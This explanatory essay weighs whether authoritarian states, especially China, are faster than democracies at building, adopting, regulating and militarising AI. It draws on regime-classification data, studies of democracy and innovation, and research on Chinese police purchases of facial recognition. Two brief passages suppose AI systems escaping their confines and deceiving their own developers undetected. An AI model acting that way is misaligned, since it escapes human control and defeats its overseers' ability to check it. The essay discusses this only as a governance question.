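# Do Authoritarian Regimes Have a Speed Advantage in Deploying and Controlling AI?

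## What does it mean to say that authoritarian states are faster with AI?

Many politicians, executives and commentators believe that authoritarian states can develop, spread and restrain artificial intelligence (AI) faster than democracies can. They usually have in mind China, the autocracy with the strongest AI industry, and compare it with the United States. The belief matters for policy because it supports the race argument, which says that democracies must not slow AI development lest an authoritarian rival overtake them. But the belief combines several claims, and two of its best-known defenders defend different ones.

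### Gardels on restraint, Wang on building

Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine Noema, argues in *Why China Will Rule AI* (2026) that open societies have "no core institution or vested authority" able to restrain AI systems that can escape their confines. In his account, scientists' warnings and papal encyclicals have no effect, and legislators cannot keep up. When the heads of AI companies ask for regulation, people suspect them of wanting a cartel, and the American president calls the worries a hoax. The best such a society can hope for is that the companies slow down voluntarily. China's Communist Party, he argues, can simply decide to impose control, because it can easily use its power and is very unlikely to lose it.

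As evidence that the Party is deciding, Gardels cites a September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security. Chen lists the threats that AI poses to political and ideological security, cybersecurity and state secrets, and in military struggle. The list shows that the government has identified what it fears, but the first item is hostile forces using deepfakes and automated trolls to spread political rumours, which is a worry about people misusing AI. Gardels is worried about AI that nobody can control, and he notes that official Chinese propaganda dismisses Western warnings of that kind as fear-mongering. A government may have all the authority it needs to address this problem and still not use it.

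Dan Wang, a research fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution who published *Breakneck* in August 2025, focuses on building. He worked in China as a technology analyst from 2017 to 2023, according to The Wire China's *Dan Wang on China's Engineering State Versus America's Lawyerly Society* (2025). He describes China as an engineering state that concentrates resources on enormous tasks and finishes them, and the United States as a lawyerly society that protects inventions and fortunes well but builds slowly.

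In *2025 letter*, a look back at that year, Wang gave China's engineering state good odds in AI. China's electrical generating capacity had risen from a third of the American level in 2000 to more than two and a half times the American level in 2024, and data centres need a great deal of power. He also wrote that Leninist parties exist to run campaigns that enlist the whole of society, and Beijing had set targets for putting AI to use everywhere. He saw compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, as the main bottleneck, and thought China might do better than the United States once it eased.

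By November 2026 Wang had changed his mind, or at least shifted considerably. In *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, he writes that he used to think the engineering state was better placed in the long run. Now the gap in compute is widening. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese laboratories, and Beijing adds its own restrictions because it wants them to buy domestic chips, which Wang thinks will need at least another decade to come close to American ones. The leaders of Chinese laboratories also remember how the state turned its regulators on the technology entrepreneur Jack Ma in 2020. China's economy suffers from high unemployment and weak consumption, while American businesses are energetically finding new uses for AI.

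Few of the strengths and weaknesses Wang lists result from the absence of free elections. The export controls come from Washington, weak consumption is a feature of the Chinese economy in 2026, and power stations depend on planning and engineering, which some democracies also do well. The exception is the founders' fear, which comes from a state that no court or legislature can restrain. Gardels counts this unchecked power as China's strength, but the same power that lets the Party restrain an AI company overnight also makes it risky to build one.

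### Four claims in one

Gardels and Wang can both be right, because the speed claim breaks down into at least four:

- Development: how soon a country's firms match the best AI models anywhere. The measure is the frontier gap, the time by which one country's best models trail another's.
- Building and adoption: how soon a country puts up data centres and the power supply for them, and how soon AI reaches everyday use across firms and offices, a process that economists call diffusion.
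- Regulation and stopping: how soon a government can make binding rules for AI, enforce them, and halt a model or a company.
- Military use: how soon armed forces put AI into service and learn to fight with it.

A country can lead on one of these and trail on another. An essay in the policy journal American Affairs describes the United States and China as near opposites. The United States places many regulatory barriers on physical construction but hesitates to regulate algorithms and models. China subsidises data centres and actively regulates algorithms, with registries of data and in some cases ethics committees. Wang estimates that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead on models, but the value of that lead is disputed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that as good models become cheap and abundant, the advantage passes from whoever builds the best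 one to whoever deploys AI most effectively across an economy.

Being faster in one way can also make a state slower in another. The campaign against Ma and others was fast regulation, but if Wang is right, it has made entrepreneurs more timid ever since. Beijing was also able to decide quickly to press laboratories to buy domestic chips, but that pressure slows them down. So it makes little sense to combine the four kinds of speed into a single score. Military use also needs separate evidence. Wang points out that China, as the world's manufacturer, could produce more drones and munitions, but manufacturing capacity is little evidence of whether officers trust the software.

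### Control through AI and control over AI

Control through AI means using AI to govern people, for example with cameras that recognise faces or software that finds forbidden messages. Control over AI means governing AI systems and the firms that make them. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write about control through AI in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They argue that the technology has inherent weaknesses, though they say many people see it as a silver bullet that makes repression cheaper, faster and more precise.

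Gardels conflates political control with control over AI systems when he writes that in China, aligning AI with human wishes amounts to aligning it with the Party. When a state forces a chatbot to avoid certain subjects, it controls a firm in order to control what citizens read. This shows that the state can make a company change its product, but it is much weaker evidence that the state could catch an AI system that deceives its own developers. A censor can tell whether a chatbot's answer breaks the rule by reading it, but successful deception would not be visible in the text.

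### What counts as an autocracy

An autocracy, or authoritarian regime, is a state whose voters cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections and whose rulers face few independent checks. To apply a definition like this across the world, many researchers turn to Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that puts detailed questions about each country to more than 4,000 experts. Its Regimes of the World scheme sorts countries into four types, which Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* sets out:

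- In a closed autocracy, citizens have no right to choose the chief executive or the legislature in multi-party elections.
- In an electoral autocracy, such elections take place, but citizens lack the freedoms of speech or association that would make them free and fair.
- In an electoral democracy, the elections are meaningful, free and fair.
- In a liberal democracy, citizens also enjoy individual and minority rights and equality before the law, and courts and the legislature constrain the executive.

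*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It classes China as a closed autocracy and India as an electoral one. It still classes the United States as a democracy but, for the first time in over fifty years, not as a liberal one, and its measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025 alone. The democratic side of the usual comparison is therefore changing, and this happened while Wang was growing more hopeful about American AI.

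The classification is rough near the boundary because it turns a score from 0 to 1 into a yes or a no. In Our World in Data's example, Zambia counted as an autocracy from 1994 to 2004, with a score of 0.49, and as a democracy from 2005 to 2007, after barely crossing 0.5. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries so close to the cutoff that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, who invented the scheme, found that it classifies 7 to 12 per cent of cases (one country in one year) differently from other datasets, partly because it more often counts regimes that manipulate elections as autocracies.

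Scholars also disagree about how to define autocracy. Anderson, Brownlee and Clarke (2021), in *Autocracy*, object that leading works define it merely as the lack of democracy. They propose "politically exclusive rule" instead, which leaves a third group of regimes that are neither autocracies nor democracies. China is an autocracy under all of these definitions, but the choice matters for India, the world's most populous country. V-Dem codes India as an autocracy, so its record with AI counts as part of the autocracies' record, though it might not under another definition.

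### What else sets China apart

State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, varies among both autocracies and democracies. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy puts China in the lowest group, together with Afghanistan, Eritrea, Myanmar, Sudan and Turkmenistan. If lacking free elections and independent courts were enough to make a state fast, the other five would be fast too. Any advantage China has must therefore come at least partly from something they lack.

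*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026), an essay on China's approach to AI, draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that successful modernisation needs a strong state and a civil society strong enough to counterbalance it. Bequelin finds that China has the strong state, with a reasonably competent and partly meritocratic bureaucracy, but lacks the counterbalance, because the Party tightly controls the media and universities and allows no independent organising. A state's strength and the lack of a counterbalance to it are separate properties. Bequelin also observes that China broadly followed a path of export-led industrialisation that Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan had taken from the 1960s onward. Japan was a democracy throughout, while South Korea and Taiwan started as dictatorships and became democracies along the way without losing the ability to build.

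Railways show how easily a country's regime type can be confused with its other traits. China laid 40,000 kilometres of high-speed line in under sixteen years, by Bequelin's count, while Wang complains that California has made very little progress on the line its voters approved in 2008. But democracies can build high-speed rail too, as Japan did when it opened its first line in 1964 under an elected government. The contrast between an engineering state and a lawyerly society is strictly one between China and the United States. Neither Chinese engineering nor the American habit of settling things through lawyers is a feature of autocracy or democracy as such.

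Size and income also complicate the comparison. V-Dem classifies four of the five most populous countries (India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan) as autocracies, so an advantage that comes from a large home market or a large pool of engineers can look like an advantage of authoritarian rule. The autocracies also range from rich to poor. *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney summary of the V-Dem findings, lists Singapore and Vietnam alongside China.

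Central planning is a separate matter. The newsletter AI Proem describes the Chinese state's role as a mix of industrial policy and private experiment rather than pure command from the top, with tools such as vouchers that help firms pay for compute. Wang goes further and thinks fierce competition between firms is probably the most underrated part of the Chinese system. If he is right, some of the speed that admirers credit to the Party comes from the market. Democracies plan too, sometimes badly. Wang thinks the Biden administration's industrial policy was so slowed by procedure that it built little before voters returned Donald Trump to office.

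### What a fair comparison needs

A little algebra shows why China and the United States cannot settle the matter between them. Suppose that a country's speed with AI, Y, depends on whether it is an autocracy (R = 1) or not (R = 0), and also on its state capacity, size, income, degree of planning and so on, written X₁ to Xₖ:

Y = a + bR + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + … + cₖXₖ + e

The speed claim is a claim about b, the effect of autocracy with everything else equal, and e stands for luck and whatever else the list leaves out. Subtract the American equation from the Chinese one, writing Δ for the difference between the two countries:

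ΔY = b + c₁ΔX₁ + c₂ΔX₂ + … + cₖΔXₖ + Δe

Even with perfect measurements of Y and every X, this is one equation with k + 1 unknown effects, plus luck. Any value of b will fit if the other effects change to compensate. Observing the same two countries for more years is of limited help, because China stays a closed autocracy throughout and most of the other differences persist too.

One way to isolate the effect of regime is to compare many countries with similar capacity, size and income but different regimes. Singapore and Taiwan make a natural pair because both are small, rich and capable, both took the same path of development, and only Taiwan is a democracy. One pair proves little, so a study needs dozens, but rich and capable autocracies are scarce. The few that exist may also have survived for reasons that affect their use of technology.

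Another way is to follow countries that change regime. The researcher measures how much AI adoption changed after the shift, then subtracts the change over the same years in similar countries that kept their regime, which removes influences common to both groups. In V-Dem's latest data, as listed by Democracy Without Borders, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia moved from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy, while Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria moved the other way. None of the six is a major developer of AI models, so studying them could show how regime affects adoption but almost nothing about how it affects frontier development. Some also sit close to the threshold, where a change of label may reflect hardly any change in how the country works, as it did in Zambia twenty years ago. And a coup or an economic crisis can change both the regime and the pace of investment, in which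 case the method wrongly attributes the effect on investment to the regime.

Researchers can also compare places within one country, such as Chinese cities whose police faced different amounts of unrest. National law, language, export controls and the ruling party are the same for all of them, which rules out most of the factors other than regime that could explain a difference in speed. But the regime is the same too, so such a study can show that a particular habit of authoritarian government, such as heavy spending on surveillance, speeds up particular firms, but not how those firms would have fared under a democracy, which might have spent the money on something that helped them more.

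The best clue to the cause of a pattern is usually which other countries show it. If capable democracies such as Japan or Taiwan also show it, it is probably common to capable states in general. If China shows it but Vietnam and Singapore do not, the cause is more likely China's size or history. A pattern is good evidence about autocracy itself only if it separates autocracies from democracies of similar capacity, size and income.

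## Do autocracies innovate more or less than democracies in general?

Democracies invent more than autocracies on average. In a comparison on LSE Blogs, non-democratic countries have substantially lower innovation scores, and the gap remains under a different measure of democracy. But there are large exceptions. China and Vietnam score well above what their economies would predict, while India and Indonesia, which the comparison counts as democracies, score badly. Democracies also tend to be richer and better educated, either of which could explain why they invent more. The speed claim depends on b in the equation above, the effect of autocracy with everything else equal.

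Economists have tried for decades to estimate something like b from data on growth, productivity and patents. Hardly any of this work concerns AI, and several of the main datasets stop in 2010. But the datasets cover well over a hundred countries, so of all the evidence on the speed claim, this bears most directly on autocracy in general rather than on China in particular.

### What unchecked power does to inventors

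The most familiar worry about innovation in autocracies is expropriation. Suppose a new firm costs 10 million dollars to start and has a one-in-eight chance of becoming worth 100 million. The average payoff is 12.5 million, so investors fund it. If they think there is a one-in-four chance that the state will seize or ruin the firm once it succeeds, the average payoff drops to about 9.4 million, below the startup cost, and nobody funds it. This can happen even if the ruler never seizes anything. The risk varies a good deal among autocracies. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) points out that Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain combine little democracy with strong market institutions.

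Rulers also have a motive to hold back technologies that help people organise. Soviet authorities kept photocopiers locked up for this reason. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) cites the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen for the conventional view that autocracy harms innovation. In his theory, dictators rationally restrict civil liberties and the flow of information to stay in office, accepting slower technological change and therefore less wealth for themselves.

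Such restrictions hurt research that has nothing to do with politics. Yoon and colleagues argue that inventors mostly recombine existing ideas, so anything that makes ideas harder to find makes inventions rarer. Karpa and colleagues call censorship a tax on information, and report that in 2013 Peking University charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the Chinese internet and $14.50 for the whole web. They also report that local governments in China withhold data that would help self-driving car research, because releasing it could get officials into trouble.

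Talented people may also leave autocracies. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists in the 1930s, including Albert Einstein. An autocracy can close its borders to keep scientists in, as the Soviet Union did, but they then lose touch with colleagues abroad.

The argument that autocracies innovate more also starts from their lack of checks. A government that voters cannot remove can put money into one field for years, plan beyond the next election, and push projects past landowners, unions and courts. Yoon and colleagues describe a top-down research culture in China and Vietnam that gets scientists to follow national priorities and speeds up funding.

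Each of these advantages has limits. Democracies can also concentrate funds on a high priority, as the United States did in 1966, when NASA took more than 4 per cent of the federal budget at the height of the Apollo programme. Long horizons depend on the ruler feeling safe, and a dictator who fears a coup next year may plan less far ahead than a party that expects to return to office. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) measures farsighted benevolence using indicators that an enlightened autocrat would care about, and finds no sign that choosing autocracy is a gamble worth taking for development. Overriding objectors who are merely obstructive saves time, but some objectors are right, and overriding them does harm.

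### What the cross-country studies found

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known estimate of democracy's effect on income. It covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, including 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. In its estimates, a country that democratised had income per head about 20 per cent higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have had. Three methods gave similar results: a regression that controls for each country's recent income, a comparison with non-democracies whose income had followed a similar path, and a method that uses regional waves of democratisation to predict which countries would democratise.

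The effect is small each year and accumulates. If democracy raises income by β in the first year, and a share ρ of any gain carries over to the next year, the long-run gain is

β / (1 − ρ)

In one of their versions, β is 0.94 per cent and ρ is 0.962, which gives a long-run gain of about 25 per cent, with 19 percentage points of it coming within 25 years. The result is sensitive to ρ, and the long-run gain would be 19 per cent if ρ were 0.95.

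Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy raises income, but they found no reliable evidence that it increases innovation. The channels they identified were more schooling, more tax revenue and more economic reform. The closest thing to technology in their data is total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour cannot account for. Their estimates of democracy's effect on it after 25 years range from a 12 per cent decrease to a 7 per cent increase, and none differs reliably from zero.

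Knutsen found the opposite in 2015, using some data series that go back to the early nineteenth century. He concluded that democracy increases the growth that comes from technological change, even after allowing for fixed differences between countries and for the effect of growth on democracy. The longer period may explain part of the disagreement. Productivity is also hard to measure, which may explain some of it too. Economists calculate it as the part of output that measured inputs don't explain, and it can rise when a poor country adopts foreign machines without inventing anything.

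Patents are a more direct measure. In *Does democracy cause innovation?*, Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) used them to test what they call the Popper hypothesis, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that societies open to criticism produce more new ideas. Using data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010, they compared those that democratised with those that did not. They found that democratisation had no direct positive effect on how many patents a country produced, how often later patents cited them or how original they were. Wang, Feng and colleagues, in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, covered 132 countries from 1980 to 2017, counted trademark applications as well as patents, and used a different statistical method. Yoon and colleagues cite this second paper as showing that democracy promotes innovation.

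Yoon and colleagues tested whether democracy affects innovation indirectly, through freer information. Using data on 121 countries from 2000 to 2010, they measured information by press freedom and innovation by patents granted in the United States. A shift from clear autocracy to clear democracy, 12 points on a 20-point scale, was associated with about 6 per cent more patents through the information channel. The channel through market institutions added almost nothing.

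The 6 per cent figure covers only the part of democracy's effect on innovation that runs through information. Yoon and colleagues also found a negative direct effect, and the information channel offset only about 16 per cent of it. For the same 12-point shift, their estimate of the total effect implies nearly 30 per cent fewer patents, although the uncertainty range includes zero.

Two other studies come closer to testing the proposed mechanisms. Zuazu-Bermejo (2015), in *Political Institutions, Technology and Growth*, studied 61 industries in 89 countries from 1990 to 2010 and found that moves towards democracy raised growth in technologically developed industries. Academe Blog's *Academic Freedom May Lead to Economic Growth through Innovation* (2023) describes research covering 92 per cent of the world's inventive activity since the start of the twentieth century. The estimated effect of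 the decline in academic freedom over the previous decade was a 4.0 to 6.7 per cent reduction in patents worldwide. That supports the argument about restricted ideas, but academic freedom can also decline in democracies.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that causation can run both ways. Acemoglu and colleagues show that income typically dips just before a country democratises. If the economy would have recovered anyway, a study that ignores the dip will wrongly attribute the recovery to democracy. They control for the dip, but the working paper *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* treats that as insufficient. It uses a survey of 165 country experts to separate transitions caused by economic turmoil from the rest, and finds no sign that democracy raised growth after the rest. The Cato Institute's *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth?* accepts that democracy raised growth but attributes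 this to powerful democracies favouring other democracies, in which case the benefit would depend more on foreign policy than on elections or courts.

Patents are also a poor measure of innovation. Gao and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both relied on American patent data, and a firm with no American customers has little reason to file there. A country that democratises and opens to trade may therefore file more American patents without becoming more inventive. This bias should favour democracy, so Gao and colleagues' failure to find a benefit is stronger evidence against one. Counting patents filed at home has a different problem. Karpa and colleagues note that China produces more of them, but of lower average quality. AI laboratories also keep much of what they learn secret or publish it instead of patenting it, so patent counts would miss it in democracies and autocracies alike.

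The relationship between democracy and innovation may be U-shaped. *The Political U* (2026), which covers about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024, reports that hybrid regimes, which have some democratic institutions but weak accountability, perform about 20 per cent worse than both full democracies and full autocracies. A study that fits a straight line from autocracy to democracy would average the fall and the rise, and might find no relationship.

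Above all, there are too few regime changes to learn from. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, tested the standard method by simulation. He shuffled real records of income and democracy to remove any link between them, added an artificial effect of democracy of known size, and counted how often the method detected it. Even with 180 countries and two centuries of data, the method detected the effect four times in five only when democracy made countries at least about 16 per cent richer. With 125 countries, the threshold was 18 per cent. Only 48 countries changed regime after 1970.

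His simulations used income, and patents may vary more from year to year, which would make effects even harder to detect. An effect of 6 per cent on patents is therefore far too small for such studies to find reliably. Statistically significant results also tend to overstate the effect, so the 20 per cent figure for growth may be too high. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found an average of 10 per cent.

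Reviews of the whole literature on growth mildly favour democracy. Iwasaki (2026), in *The Democracy–Growth Nexus Revisited*, combined 1,841 estimates from 98 studies and found a partial correlation of 0.019 to 0.033 between democracy and growth. Squaring the larger figure gives democracy's share of the variation in growth that other factors leave unexplained, about 0.1 per cent, though small yearly effects can add up over decades. Lindberg, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Economic, Human Development, and Climate Impacts of Democracy*, also weighed the rigour of the studies and concluded that democracy improves growth.

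Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025) finds no general economic advantage for democracies but finds that their growth is steadier. If autocracies vary more, some will be among the world's fastest-growing countries at any given time and others among the slowest, even if the average autocracy does no better than the average democracy. China's growth therefore shows how well an autocracy can do, but not the effect autocracy usually has.

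### Soviet rockets and Soviet computers

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961. It also had an early success in computing, when Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had an electronic computer working by 1951, one of the first in continental Europe. Yet by the 1970s the country was copying IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, for its main family of computers. The first copies appeared after IBM had introduced a successor.

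Repression cannot explain the difference, because it hit both fields. In 1938 the secret police arrested Sergei Korolev, who later became chief designer of the space programme, and held him prisoner for six years. In the early 1950s the Soviet press denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience, but engineers kept building computers, which the armed forces needed.

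The fields differed in who used the product and how anyone could tell whether it worked. A rocket had one customer, the state, which knew what it wanted and was willing to pay. A few dozen rockets were enough, so engineers could pick the best components and test them one by one. Nobody could hide a failed launch from the leadership. Design bureaus competed for the work, which gave the planners some of the benefits of a market.

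Computers were useful only if thousands of factories and offices adopted them, which required software, spare parts, repairs and suppliers who responded to complaints. Soviet managers earned rewards for meeting production quotas, but installing a computer interrupted production, and accurate electronic records would have exposed managers who padded their figures. In the early 1960s, Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network to run the planned economy. Ministries fought over who would control it, and the leadership never fully funded it. Western export controls added to these problems, especially because the Soviet computer industry had chosen to copy Western designs.

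The Soviet advantage had limits even in space. The moon programme started late, designers quarrelled over it, and all four launches of its N1 rocket, from 1969 to 1972, failed. The United States, a democracy, reached the moon with the same concentrated, state-funded approach.

The weakness in computing seems to come more from central planning than from dictatorship. South Korea was under a military-backed government when Samsung developed its first memory chips in 1983, and Taiwan was under martial law when a state research institute spun off the chipmaker UMC in 1980. Both were autocracies, but their firms sold to demanding customers abroad and could go out of business. China today is more like them than like the Soviet Union.

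AI resembles both Soviet fields. Training a large model, like building a rocket, requires concentrating a lot of money and equipment, and developers can test the result. Putting AI to use across an economy depends on thousands of separate users, as computing did. Karpa and colleagues expect China to do well if progress in research comes from applying more data to known methods, and the United States to keep its lead if progress depends on a new idea as important as deep learning, the method behind today's models. They argue that researchers who feel watched take the quickest safe route to a result, which is adequate for improving a known method but bad for finding a new one.

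### What the crackdown did to Chinese start-ups

China offers a direct test of the expropriation argument. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Days later the authorities halted what would have been the world's largest stock market listing, that of Ant Group, a payments company he had also founded. Antitrust guidelines for internet platforms took effect on 7 February 2021. In April the antitrust regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, 4 per cent of its sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its site, and in October it fined the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan.

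Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, examined how the guidelines affected other companies. They sorted 19,196 new companies and 16,984 investments from the year before and the year after the guidelines into 168 industries. They then compared the 41 industries where Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and three other giants had a strong presence with the remaining 127. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, their later summary, reports that monthly investments in the 41 industries fell by 22.66 per cent relative to the others, and the founding of new firms by 17.37 per cent. Early-stage funding fell most. If the giants had been holding back competitors, restraining them should have brought in more new firms. The start-ups that did appear were less likely to resemble the big platforms.

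The study's estimate of the fall could be too low or too high. The government published a draft of the guidelines in November 2020, and some investors probably pulled back then, in months that the study counts as "before", which would make the true fall larger. The estimate would be too high if money moved from affected industries to the rest, because the study would count that money twice. If each group started with 100 investments and 10 switched, the affected industries would have 90 and the others 110, a relative fall of 18 per cent with no overall loss. Some money may have moved this way, since eMarketer's *China's tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021* shows that total funding rose to a new high in the year of the crackdown.

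The affected industries also include education and video games, on which the government imposed harsh separate rules in the summer of 2021, so the estimate probably reflects the whole campaign more than the antitrust guidelines alone. Rong and colleagues excluded the industries that the state had consistently backed under its Made in China 2025 plan, including robots and advanced information technology, so their figures describe the consumer internet better than chips or AI.

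The number of new tech start-ups fell by more than 20 per cent from 2022 to 2023, according to Chinese ministry data in The Diplomat (2024). But interest rates and a weak economy were also affecting start-ups by then, and there is no comparison group to separate their effects from those of the crackdown.

New rules can frighten investors in democracies too. Rong and colleagues point to similar side effects from privacy laws in Europe and California. In China, Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou (2024), in *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment*, found that a 2016 law had already cut venture funding substantially. China's actions in 2021 differed in their speed and severity. Firms had little time to adjust, and Alibaba had no independent court to which it could realistically appeal.

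The state has since taken over part of the investors' role. After a budget reform limited subsidies, local governments turned to running venture funds. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* links this change to fewer but better new firms, and to more private investment alongside the government's. ECGI's *The hidden tradeoff in public venture capital*, using twenty years of data from 280 Chinese cities, also finds that these funds reduce the number of new firms, because money moves from other sectors into those that officials favour. AI is one of the favoured sectors. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of China's best-known AI laboratories, both started in 2023, and DeepSeek's money came from its founder's hedge fund, not from venture investors.

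KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* reports that the regulator declared Alibaba's "rectification" complete after three years. But founders still cannot count on keeping or selling what they build. Chinese regulators have vetoed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, according to the newsletter that carried Rong and colleagues' summary.

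## Did police purchases of facial recognition speed up China's AI firms?

The Chinese state can ruin an AI firm, but its police forces also buy large amounts of facial recognition software, which compares faces on camera with stored photographs. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) argues that the regime and the firms strengthen each other, because the software helps local governments suppress unrest and the police contracts help the firms develop more software. It adds that a ruler who relies on such products may find it easier to commit to not seizing the firms. The study comes closer than any other to showing that an autocrat's own motives sped up AI development, but it covers only one branch of AI in one country.

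### Unrest, contracts and software

Beraja and colleagues combined three sets of records. Their records of unrest came from GDELT, a project whose software extracts events from news reports around the world. The data included 9,267 events in China from 2014 to 2020, which they sorted into protests, demands (such as calls for a change of policy) and threats (such as a threatened boycott). In an average prefecture, the tier of government below the province, only about a quarter of the events were protests.

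The purchase data come from a finance ministry database of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with Chinese facial recognition firms. Only 1,095 of the 7,837 firms identified, or 14 per cent, had won any contract. The contracts can be very large. In 2018 a police department in Heilongjiang, a province in the north-east, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

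The economists measured output by counting software products. Chinese firms must register new products and major upgrades with the industry ministry, and the register seems fairly complete, since it contained all 103 products that Megvii, a leading facial recognition firm, listed in its share prospectus. The economists labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network on them to sort the rest into government software, commercial software and software with no clear customer. The network identified the customer correctly about 72 per cent of the time, so the totals are more reliable than the split between government and commercial products.

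### Did unrest lead to purchases?

Police in cities with many protests may buy more facial recognition because those cities are bigger or richer, so the economists compared each prefecture with itself in other quarters and subtracted changes that affected the whole country. About 18 more events of unrest led to roughly 0.7 more police AI contracts in the next quarter, against an average of 1.7 per quarter. Measured in standard deviations, which show how much a figure typically varies, a rise of one in unrest led to a rise of about 0.20 in contracts. Purchases barely rose before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

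A third factor could still cause both the protests and the police purchases. For example, factory closures might set off protests and also bring in emergency money from Beijing, which the police spend on software. To deal with this, the economists used the weather as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes unrest by chance and has no other connection with police purchases. On a tense day, a thunderstorm may keep people at home in one city while a crowd gathers under clear skies in another. If good weather adds two protests in one quarter and 0.4 contracts in the next, each protest accounts for 0.2 contracts, as long as the weather affects police purchases only through the protests.

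The study gave an algorithm 18 weather measures, plus whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, and used it to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Leaving the choice to an algorithm removes the temptation to try combinations until one gives the desired result. The estimated effect of unrest on purchases was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, well above the estimate from the simple comparison. But the algorithm splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 random starts was 0.24, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Storms might also lead to purchases directly by damaging cameras, but weather alone did not predict purchases.

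The police made other changes that suggest they were using the software and not just showing it off. After unrest they bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images that facial recognition needs. A year after buying the software they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs.

### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead studied what happened when the weather favoured protest. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of AI than it did elsewhere. An extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras without AI made no difference. Neither did AI bought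 by banks, hospitals and schools, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

This is the weakest of the study's main results. Only the weather varies by chance, while the amount of AI depends on police decisions, and in two of the four versions of the estimate the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Unrest is also measured by counting news reports. A local government that buys facial recognition may put more pressure on reporters too, which would reduce reported unrest even if real unrest did not fall. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that the pattern is the same for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently. This makes the objection less likely to be right, but news data can't settle whether it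 is.

*How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes, 2023), an MIT News article, quotes Martin Beraja saying the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest". If so, local governments have a reason to keep buying it.

### What a first contract did for a firm

The economists call a contract politically motivated if a police or security agency signed it in a prefecture that had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They acknowledge that they infer the motive from the timing because they cannot observe it. Some of these contracts must be routine purchases that happened to follow unrest, and some purchases in prefectures with less unrest must be politically motivated.

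They then ran an event study, which tracks how firms' output changes from the date of their first politically motivated contract, allowing for each firm's usual level and for trends that affect every firm. Before the contract, the future winners were not pulling ahead. Two years after it, they had released about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of the ten were commercial, three or four were for governments, and the rest had no clear customer. When the economists classified contracts by unrest predicted from the weather instead of unrest reported in the news, the increase was about nine products. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford summary of the 2021 working paper, gives somewhat lower figures of about four more commercial products and three more for governments.

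A firm that wins a police contract just after a protest may have good political connections, which could help it in other ways. To address this, the economists used triple differences, a method that adds a third comparison to those between before and after and between winners and non-winners. They compared police contractors with firms whose first government contract came from a bank, hospital, school or other non-police agency, also in a place that had just had unrest. Police contracts added about 10 more products over two years than the other contracts did. When the economists controlled for firm size and contract value, the difference shrank to about four, and the margin of error included zero. They object that money is one way a contract helps a firm, so these controls remove part of the effect they want to measure. In the version based on weather, the same controls also leave about four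 products, but the margin of error excludes zero. The advantage of a police contract over other government contracts is therefore probably between four and ten products.

Beraja and colleagues also report that a politically motivated contract tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting, an increase of 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points from a very low base. All 7,837 firms together made only 176 export deals, and only 1 per cent of the firms that won a politically motivated contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The increase may be larger than that 1 per cent because the regression gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries. A few big companies could be responsible for most of the increase.

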